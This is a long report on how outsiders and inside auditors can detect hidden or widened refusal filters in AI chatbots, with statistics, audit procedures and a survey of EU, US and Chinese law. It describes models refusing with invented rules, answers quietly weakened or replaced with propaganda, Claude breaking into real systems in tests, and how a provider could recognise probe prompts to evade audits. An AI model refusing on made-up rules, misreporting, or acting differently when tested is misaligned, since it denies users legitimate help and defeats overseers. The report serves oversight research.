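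Several models justified their refusals with rules that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist. When Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, it said it could not target world leaders and that this applied "to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. A user who saw only one of these refusals would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

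The Board could not determine the cause, but suggested biases in the training data, side effects of later training, deliberate policy, or some mixture. Speech laws alone do not easily explain the refusal rates, since Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest rate of the ten. Models may have learned to treat anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive.

A study published in Nature in May 2026 supports the training-data explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that the study found evidence of Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data, and that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English. ABC News reports that the study found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. A political slant can therefore appear even if no one at the AI company decided to add a filter.

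Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate political censorship from ordinary caution. They wrote 3,600 politically sensitive prompts based on censored tweets and on questions likely to trigger censorship in China. They then replaced each prompt with a harmless question that only named its topics: "Can you answer questions about" them? If a model refused even that, they counted it as censorship. Their measure of the difference is

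S = 1 − R_c / R_r

where R_r is the refusal rate on the original prompts and R_c is the rate on the harmless versions. If a model refused 20% of the originals and 5% of the harmless questions, S would be 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the refusals disappeared with the provocative wording. They concluded that most of the seven models they tested, all now old, censored to some degree. The method is a good way to find a topic that a model avoids altogether. It cannot show that somebody chose the topic for political reasons, because clumsy safety training can also make a model avoid a whole subject.

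The Board's results cover a single month and leave out much of what users encounter. The testers reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, turned off those services' optional content filters, and asked only in English. The findings therefore apply to the models' trained behavior, not to any chatbot. Still, anyone could repeat the same seven requests next year and use the March 2026 figures as a baseline for any of the models still available.

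The Associated Press asked several AI companies to respond to the study and was apparently still waiting for replies when ABC News carried the AP story on the morning of publication.

### How many prompts does it take?

Suppose a tester wants to notice when refusals on some subject rise from 2% to 4%. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of noticing a real change (the power). If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new refusal rates, the number of prompts needed in each round is roughly

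n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. For a rise from 2% to 4%, this gives about 1,140 prompts per round.

The formula treats the two rounds as separate samples. With a fixed probe set, the tester can do better by looking only at the prompts whose result changed. By chance, about as many prompts would switch from "refused" to "answered" as the other way. If six prompts changed, they would all switch in the same direction by chance only about 3% of the time, so six new refusals with no switches back would be unusual. The same calculation gives 12.5% for four new refusals on the Israel pages and 50% for two on GPT-5's abortion pages. Neither result is convincing by itself, which is why the 100 repeats mattered so much for GPT-4.1.

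Watching many subjects at once also produces false alarms. AI Watchman has 52 categories, so a year of fortnightly rounds would involve 52 × 26 = 1,352 comparisons. At the 5% level, about 68 of them would raise an alarm even if no company changed anything, and half of those would look like rises. Some political news nearly always falls in the same week, so a researcher who looked for an explanation afterward would often find one.

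The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The tester then has about a 5% chance of raising any false alarm in the whole year, but needs about three times as many prompts.

| Change in the refusal rate | Prompts per round, one comparison | Prompts per round and category, corrected for 1,352 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 2.03% | 3.4 million | 10.8 million |
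| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 3,580 |
| 2% to 10% | 135 | 420 |
| 2% to 50% | about 10 | about 30 |

The tester would need about 186,000 prompts every two weeks to catch a doubling from 2% in any of 52 categories. AI Watchman averages about 60 pages per category. If each page counts as an independent test, that is enough to detect a jump from 2% to roughly 16% in one category, or to about a third after the correction.

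Retesting takes less work. The tester can accept the 68 false alarms and check each with a new batch of prompts on the same subject. At the 5% level, three or four would survive the first retest and probably none the second. Some real changes would also drop out. With 80% power each time, 64% of them would be detected in both the original test and one retest, and 51% in the original test and two retests. Using a larger batch for the retest reduces this loss.

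As the first row of the table shows, random prompts are impractical for detecting a filter as narrow as the hidden limits on Fable 5, which affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Sending 10,000 random prompts would give a 95% chance of hitting such a filter at least once, but the tester couldn't distinguish one extra refusal from normal variation in the about 200 ordinary ones. To detect the filter as a rise in the overall refusal rate, the tester would need 3.4 million prompts per round.

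Targeted prompts make a narrow filter much easier to detect. A filter that affects 0.03% of all traffic may block half the requests on its own subject, and the last row shows that about 30 prompts on that subject would then be enough, even after the correction. A tester could cover 52 subjects this way with about 1,560 prompts per round, but someone has to think of each subject first. AI Watchman's topics come mostly from opinion polling, and a list like that is unlikely to include questions about training language models.

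Errors in judging the replies matter most when refusals are rare. The Oversight Board's classifiers wrongly labeled 5 of 184 compliant responses as refusals, or 2.7%. This hardly affects a comparison between refusal rates of 14% and 34%. But with the same error rate, a true refusal rate of 2% would be measured as 4.6%, and a true 4% as 6.5%. Detecting that increase would then take about 2,300 prompts per round instead of 1,140. Errors can also make the refusal rate appear to change when a new model only phrases its answers differently. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1.

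Cost limits repeated testing from outside. One round of AI Watchman cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, so testing all three weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300. If the researchers sent every prompt 15 to 25 times, the yearly cost would be about $170,000 to $360,000, which is a large amount for a university group but a small one for an AI company. Shorter prompts would cut the cost a great deal, since the researchers pay for the model to read and repeat whole encyclopedia articles.

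### Changes that a refusal count misses

A refusal count cannot detect a secretly weakened answer. Dai and colleagues found that some models agreed to repeat a text but then stopped partway, left out sections, or offered a "neutral" summary. When they asked DeepSeek in April 2025 to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it instead produced a text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman did not count such replies as refusals because sorting them took too much manual work. GPT-5's low refusal rate may therefore partly reflect a change in how it declines requests. Yadav and colleagues also excluded what they call soft censorship, such as selective framing.

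Testers can look for weakened answers by setting tasks with checkable results. If a model normally solves 80% of a set of programming problems and a hidden filter cuts this to 60%, a tester would need about 80 problems per round to detect the drop. An ordinary update can also make a model worse, so the tester should include similar problems on a subject that nobody has a reason to filter. Showing that the programming score fell by 20 points while the comparison score stayed the same would take about 140 problems of each kind. This method could have detected the limits on Fable 5, if anyone had suspected them. It would work less well for a question such as whether a politician is honest, which has no answer key.

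Results can also depend on how testers reach the model, because the public chat window can have extra filters and instructions that the developer API lacks. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) therefore audited the API and chat versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as separate systems, and measured the gap between the two versions of each. Tests that use only the API, like AI Watchman and the Board's study, can miss a filter in the app. Researchers use the API anyway because it is easier to automate.

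Filters can also vary by country and language. AI Forensics, a group that investigates online platforms, built a system that sends translated prompts to Microsoft's Copilot through home internet connections in different countries and can repeat the process at set intervals. In an early test, DeepSeek refused to discuss Taiwan in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but answered in Russian, so testers cannot assume that a result in one language holds in another.

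Testers can imitate a user's country more easily than a user's account. Chatbots now store users' jobs, preferences and past conversations, and companies give some customers more access than others. A tester can open a new account in Thailand, but cannot easily create one with three years of a Thai journalist's history. Volunteers could send probes from their own accounts, but they would risk attracting attention. Testing more kinds of account in each country also multiplies the number of prompts. Sending 1,140 prompts from each of five kinds of account in 20 countries would take 114,000 prompts per round.

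When testers find a change, model updates make its cause hard to identify. Some providers let developers request either a dated version of a model or the latest one, and a careful tester would test both. If only the latest version changes, the new model is the likely cause. If the dated version also starts refusing, something outside the model has probably changed, such as a classifier or a hidden instruction, or the provider has altered a version it presents as fixed. Chatbots that search the web add another source of variation, because their answers can change when web content does. Only someone inside the provider can compare its internal versions directly.

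### When the company recognizes the test

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. An AI company could detect an audit in the same way with much less effort. AI Watchman's prompts all begin with the same few words, its texts are public, and its requests arrive in large batches. A list of SHA-256 hashes of all 3,121 English texts would take about 100 kilobytes. The company could check the text in each request against the list and turn off its undeclared filters whenever it found a match. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or DeepSeek did this, and the refusals AI Watchman recorded suggest that they did not.

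*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies a closely related problem, in which an auditor questions a model to estimate whether it treats two groups of people equally. Afterward, the company may switch to any other model of the same type that gives identical answers to the auditor's questions. An audit is manipulation-proof if every model the company could switch to would have nearly the same fairness score. With a simple model, well-chosen questions can achieve this because the answers determine most of its behavior.

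Godinot, Tredan and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, showed that when a model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing questions does better than picking them at random. Their proof concerns measures such as equal treatment of groups, but the reasoning should carry over to refusals. A large language model can memorize a few thousand answers and behave differently everywhere else, so a perfect result on a known probe set is almost no evidence of how it handles other prompts.

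The best reply is to keep the probes secret and use each one only once. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write a pool of 30,000 prompts on the chosen subjects, worded as ordinary users would word them.
2. Commit to each prompt with a random string, and publish the root of the resulting Merkle tree before testing begins.
3. In each round, use a public source of randomness, such as a lottery draw, to pick 1,140 unused prompts.
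4. Send them from ordinary accounts at ordinary times, mixed with unrelated questions.
5. Publish the prompts, the answers and the random strings, so that anyone can check them against the root.

The pool would last for 26 rounds, or a year. The company could not prepare for prompts it had never seen. The commitment also protects the company, because it stops the auditor from writing prompts after a change or quietly dropping the ones that gave dull results. To prove that the published answers were genuine, the auditor would need signed responses from the company. Without these, others could only try the prompts themselves and check for similar results.

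An auditor who uses new prompts every time cannot compare results for the same prompt across rounds, and so needs the larger sample sizes in the table. Reusing secret prompts would not solve this, because the company sees every prompt and could recognize it the next time. One compromise is to run a public probe set alongside the secret one. If the auditor randomly splits one pool of prompts between the two sets, they should produce similar refusal rates. If a system repeatedly refused 2% of the public prompts and 4% of the secret ones, the company would have to explain the difference.

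Disguised testing can conflict with a company's terms of service. Metaxa and Engler note that some social media companies have taken legal action to discourage public-interest research, and they want legislators to protect people who audit AI systems. A company could also close accounts it suspected of testing, which would interrupt the record without revealing anything about its filters.

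## What can auditors with inside access establish?

Auditors with inside access can often establish whether a filter changed, who changed it, and whether the newly blocked content belongs in a declared category, while outside testers have to guess. Inside auditors still depend on the company to show them everything, and they usually need its permission to publish what they find.

An inside auditor can read the labeling guide, search the classifier's training data for a politician's name, and look up every threshold the company has used, while an outsider mostly sees refusals. Change records should name who requested and who approved each change. The legal department should have a file of government requests to restrict a subject. Samples of blocked traffic contain what real users asked, which no set of test prompts can fully imitate.

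The auditor can also ask the company to run the same request with a filter on and then off. Comparing the two answers is the surest way to recognize a weakened one.

### An audit in order

The audit should start with the commitments, or the auditor may spend weeks reading the wrong files.

1. **Match the files.** The auditor checks the policy, labeling guide, weights and thresholds against the published commitments. If any of them does not match, the company has to explain why before the audit goes on.
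2. **Find every component.** The auditor picks live requests at random and has engineers trace each one through the servers, noting every program that read or changed it. Any program missing from the company's declared list needs an explanation.
3. **Reconcile the changes.** Every internal change record should have an entry in the public log, and every log entry should have a change record. The auditor reads the reasons given and checks them against the government requests.
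4. **Read the training data.** The auditor takes a random sample of the examples that the company has added or relabeled since the last audit, then searches for subjects in which the company or a government has an interest.
5. **Compare versions.** The auditor runs the old and new classifiers on the same prompts and reads those whose result changed.
6. **Switch off one layer at a time.** Differences between the answers show what each layer does, including any weakening.
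7. **Sample the live traffic.** The auditor sorts blocked and redirected requests by subject and looks for clusters outside the declared categories.

The second step matters most for an at-most guarantee and is the easiest to get wrong. The auditor has to draw the requests from many countries and kinds of account, or the traces will miss local filters.

Even an honest company may have an inaccurate inventory of its records and filters, and an auditor who accepts that inventory will repeat the company's mistakes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched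 about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier that filters for chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Comparing two versions of a classifier

Suppose the auditor runs an old and a new classifier on the same 100,000 prompts. The old one blocks 2,000 and the new one 2,300.

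| | New version blocks | New version allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks | 1,850 | 150 | 2,000 |
| Old version allows | 450 | 97,550 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,300 | 97,700 | 100,000 |

The net rise of 300 is 450 newly blocked prompts minus 150 newly allowed ones. Two reviewers read the 450 and decide that 380 fit the declared category and 70 do not. Of those 70, 60 concern one politician.

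The totals would not have shown this. The company could truthfully announce that its block rate had risen from 2% to 2.3% because it had improved its coverage of a declared category, and 84% of the newly blocked prompts would support that explanation. If the new version had allowed 450 previously blocked prompts instead of 150, the total would have stayed at 2,000. Sorting the totals by category might not help either, because the classifier could assign all 60 prompts to the declared category. Somebody has to read the 600 changed prompts, which would take ten hours at a minute each, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 100,000.

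Sixty blocked prompts about one politician need an explanation, but it may be innocent. If the declared category is incitement to violence and the politician recently survived an assassination attempt, many of the threats in the training data will mention him, and the classifier may have learned to treat his name as a warning sign. The auditor can replace his name with another politician's and run the 60 prompts again. If most of the blocks disappear, the name is the trigger. The auditor should then be able to find out from the training data who added the examples that mention him, and may be able to learn why from the change records. Whatever the reason, people can't ask about the politician, so the company has to fix the classifier or announce the restriction.

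The comparison could miss a political filter in two ways. First, it reveals only changes, so if both versions had the filter, the prompts it blocked would be among the 1,850 that nobody reread. The first audit of any system therefore has to examine the old version's blocks as well. Second, if only one message in 100,000 mentions the politician, a random sample of this size would contain about one such message. The auditor would need extra prompts on sensitive subjects, or could ask the company to run the new classifier silently beside the old one for a day before release. At the rates in this example, a billion messages would include 4.5 million newly blocked ones. Software could group these by the names they mention, and people could read a sample from each group.

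### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best recent evidence of how inside access works at an AI company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 covered misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and the speed of AI research, not censorship, so they are useful here only for what they show about access.

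*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

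METR had much more access for its study of research speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent just over eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending in late October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

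Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. That was reasonable for a study of research speed, but a filter auditor has to run the classifiers, because records and interviews alone would not have revealed the 60 prompts.

Readers cannot check METR's conclusion for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that readers had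 to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so it could report only that the check had been planned and dropped. If a company cut short an audit of its political filters in the same way, the fact that it did so might be the most important finding the public got.

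METR's access was most valuable for comparing Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report from August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor could compare a company's internal and public refusal policies in the same way.

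Auditors with inside access can also find ordinary errors. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, partly because of later evidence, but judged the evidence in the company's report inadequate to establish it.

### Assessments by the Global Network Initiative

Human rights assessors have more experience with censorship itself. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Member companies promise to protect users' free expression and privacy when governments demand that they remove content or hand over data. Every few years, an independent assessor examines each company's procedures and a number of real cases. The company picks the assessor from GNI's accredited list and pays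 for the work. The GNI board, which includes company representatives, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow GNI's principles and improving over time, and the public gets a summary.

These assessments mainly test procedure. An assessor can check whether a company's lawyers review each government demand and whether they did so in the chosen cases, but does not measure everything the company blocks. A company could pass with a broad filter if it adopted the filter through the proper process.

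Secrecy laws are another obstacle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left GNI in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. It objected that the US government had prevented member companies from sharing crucial information about its requests to them.

An assessment of this kind can miss a great deal, as Yahoo's case shows. In July 2016 GNI published a favorable finding on Yahoo and four other companies. That October, Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for information specified by US intelligence officials. Yahoo called the story misleading. By Reuters' account, the company's own security team discovered the program within weeks and at first suspected hackers. GNI's assessor may have been examining an earlier period, or the law may have kept the order secret from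 them. But Yahoo's security team apparently found the program without any legal file. An auditor who traces live requests could likewise discover the effect of a secret order without seeing the order, although the law might still prohibit the auditor from publishing the finding.

### Who pays the auditor, and who can publish

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. METR avoids this by taking no money from AI companies. Donations provide most of its funding, and it refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, according to METR's description of its funding, though it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Other ties are harder to avoid in a small field. During the November assessment, one member of the METR team disclosed that they had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict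 reviewed their work.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that this comparison fails on authority, because a bank cannot send its supervisor away. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is less convincing, given how bluntly METR has criticized the company's evidence. But METR notes that criticizing redactions could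 affect its future access, and a company that disliked such criticism could choose a gentler auditor.

The terms of inside access have improved in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participating company could withdraw partway through for any reason, and METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

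In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that auditors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. One reason she gives is that outsiders could then judge the auditors too, making it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. This matters even more for political filters, because people with different politics may disagree with a decision that 70 prompts do not fit a category.

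Filter audits should also be easier to publish than METR's study of research speed. A company has good reason to withhold some of the 380 prompts that fit a declared category such as weapons, since they could help people evade the filter, but it has almost no such reason to withhold the 60 about a politician. The contract could therefore let the company redact examples inside its declared categories but not outside them. The auditor would still have to paraphrase real users' messages to protect their privacy. It should also be free to report every request the company declined and every check it dropped.

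Auditors need strict rules of their own to earn this access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. A filter auditor who handles users' conversations would need to be at least as careful.

### Changes made the day after an audit

A company can change a threshold minutes after the auditors leave. Even without bad faith, findings quickly become outdated. METR's October review covered Anthropic's models as of July 15 and appeared more than three months later.

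The auditor can limit this problem by publishing the commitments it checked along with its findings. When the company logs a new version, everyone can see that the audit does not cover it. The company could send the auditor each new version with the results of a comparison like the one above, and the auditor could rerun part of the comparison before signing. This should take days rather than months, because most of the work is reading the prompts whose results changed.

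Auditors who only sign off logged versions will miss a filter that the company never logs. Suppose a company runs such a filter for the 30 days before an election. If the auditor comes once a year on a date agreed in advance, the company can switch the filter off for the visit. If the auditor inspects the live servers on 12 random days a year without warning, there is about a 65% chance that at least one visit falls within those 30 days. With 24 visits, the chance rises to about 88%. Permanent staff like METR's six at Anthropic could do better if they can inspect the live system without asking first.

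## Which laws require disclosure, and whom do they serve?

No law in the European Union, the United States or China clearly requires an AI company to announce every widening of its filters. The EU comes closest because online services there must state the restrictions they place on users' content, but lawyers disagree about how far this applies to chatbot conversations. US rules mostly penalize companies for breaking their promises and set conditions for federal purchases. China tests refusals more precisely than the EU or the US, but its aim is to make sure that services block political content.

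### Europe's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online services, and its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot to fall under these rules, Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The Act's general duties applied earlier. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission and OpenAI's own reports have treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024.

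The most relevant general duty is in Article 14. The text published by the Council of the EU requires a company to describe in its terms of service "any restrictions" it imposes on information that users provide. The company must also describe its moderation tools, including automated ones, and tell users about significant changes to the terms. This resembles an at-most guarantee, since a company that imposes an unlisted restriction breaks the law.

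But the guarantee covers only what users provide, as does the *Digital Services Act*'s definition of content moderation, which is action against illegal or forbidden information "provided by recipients of the service". Suppose OpenAI wanted to keep ChatGPT from discussing a strike at one of its suppliers. If it trained a classifier to block users' questions about the strike, Article 14 would probably require it to say so. If it instead trained the model to answer vaguely, or added a line to the system prompt, it would be shaping its own output, which the definition doesn't obviously cover. It could also lower the classifier's threshold for a category already in its terms without changing the terms.

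The free-expression lawyer Joan Barata said in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that a social network's content policies are fairly easy to state. A chatbot's are more complex, he said, because the company builds some of them into the technology without writing them as rules.

Other articles of the Act could expose a widening in different ways.

| Duty | What the company must provide | Would an unannounced widening breach it? |
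|---|---|---|
| Reports (Articles 15 and 42) | Counts of moderation measures by type of violation, and error rates for automated tools, every six months for the largest services | Only if the company omits or misreports the blocks |
| Statements of reasons (Article 17) | An explanation to each affected user, including whether software made the decision | Yes, if the restriction is covered and the user gets no explanation |
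| Risk assessment (Articles 34 and 35) | An analysis of risks to free expression and elections, among others, and measures to reduce them | Only if the company failed to assess or reduce a serious risk |

Article 17 would help users most, but it applies only to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT qualifies because it stores prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT that users create. Even then, a company could argue that refusing one question is not among the restrictions Article 17 lists, such as hiding content or suspending part of the service. Classifying ChatGPT as a host also has a drawback, because hosts have some protection from liability for what their users store. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) warns that treating a chatbot as a platform,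 which is one kind of host, would imply that its answers are someone else's material.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the stricter duties cover. According to a Politico report cited by Stan, a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under them, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so if the duties cover only searches, more than half of its use could fall outside them. Vermeulen and Lemoine read the designation more broadly, because OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and the chat function might be one. Tobias Mast of the Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, noted in early September that the Commission had not yet published its decision. In its press release, the Commission said little more than that ChatGPT is a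 hybrid service.

The strongest check is the independent audit that Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires at least once a year. The company pays for the audit and must give the auditors all relevant data and access to its premises. The auditors can't have sold it related services in the previous 12 months, and they must explain anything they couldn't check. The company then has three months to publish the report. It may remove confidential passages, but it must send the Commission the full version with its reasons for removing them, a safeguard that METR's readers didn't have for Anthropic's redactions.

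Audits of other services, published since late 2024, cover social networks, marketplaces and conventional search engines. Many ended in a negative overall opinion, but a service can receive one for failing a single obligation, so the opinion is a poor guide to hidden filtering. OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027. If the first audit takes a year and OpenAI uses the full three months allowed for publication, the public will not see the report until spring 2028.

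Researchers can also request internal data under Article 40 if a national regulator approves their project. They must study "systemic risks", which include harm to free expression, and publish their results free of charge. A company can object that the data would reveal trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, is already using this power to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for a sample of blocked prompts, sorted by subject. A separate right to publicly accessible data is less useful here because most chatbot conversations are private.

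European regulators have so far worried more about filters that block too little than too much. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, which the Digital Services Act covers because X is a designated platform. The main concern was sexualized images of real people that Grok had generated.

### The AI Act's private files

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the model's acceptable use policies, the main design choices, and how the company selected and filtered the training data. For the most capable models, it must also describe alignment training and adversarial testing. Businesses that build on a model receive a shorter document about its abilities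 and limits, and the public receives a summary of the training data.

These duties apply to the model. A separate classifier or an app's system prompt would appear in the documentation only if the company had to describe how its software components fit together. If a company trained its model to avoid a topic and left the documentation unchanged, it would probably breach the duty to keep it up to date. But the AI Office would have to request the documentation and notice the omission, and users could do neither. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining model developers on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

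### American contracts and promises

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the models' answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

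A secret political filter in an agency's chatbot would therefore violate the order, but might not if a clear notice disclosed it. A filter that protected the developer's products from criticism would probably fall outside the order because it would be commercial rather than ideological. The order also does not cover the versions that companies sell to other customers.

Agencies enforce the order through their contracts. A vendor that fails to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance (M-26-04) telling agencies to obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more detail about training, evaluations and added controls. But under the order, they should avoid demanding model weights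 where practicable, so an official is more likely to read about a classifier than to test it.

The order itself has a political slant. The only example it gives of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a frequent target of the administration that issued it. An agency could apply the rule evenly to every party, but the text strongly suggests to vendors which complaints will matter.

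The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with the president in September 2026, is voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check. Those standards will largely determine whether anyone examines refusals. A company that quietly widened a filter would break the accord only if the final terms covered such changes, and even then it might not break any law.

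The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more general powers under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The law covers chatbots, classifiers and hidden prompts, but it doesn't require a company to publish its refusal policy.

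The Model Spec's pledge about objectivity in system messages is the kind of statement the FTC could enforce. If OpenAI secretly told ChatGPT to protect a politician, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its customers. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because one that had promised nothing about neutrality would be harder to pursue. Even then, a secretly weakened answer might count as a misleading omission if customers were paying for the full model.

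The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It can impose an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company violates it. Its data security orders have commonly required an outside assessment every two years, and it could adapt that requirement to content filters.

The FTC can also demand documents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October that it was investigating possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Such records could reveal an undeclared filter, but a subpoena doesn't oblige the agency to tell the public what it finds.

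### China's refusal tests

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Inspectors can require a provider to explain its training data, labeling rules and algorithms. An inside auditor would need much the same information to look for secret censorship.

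TC260-003, a technical standard issued in February 2024, sets numerical requirements for these duties. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on it, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text sets three main tests.

| Test | Question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the service should refuse | At least 500, with 20 or more on each of 17 risks | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
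| Questions the service should answer | At least 500, with 20 or more on each required subject | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Safety of generated content | At least 2,000, covering 31 risks | 1,000 | Human reviewers accept at least 90% |

The 17 risks include subversion, separatism and damage to the national image, as well as terrorism, obscenity and several kinds of discrimination. A service may answer no more than 15 of a sample of 300 questions that it should refuse. Providers also need a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.

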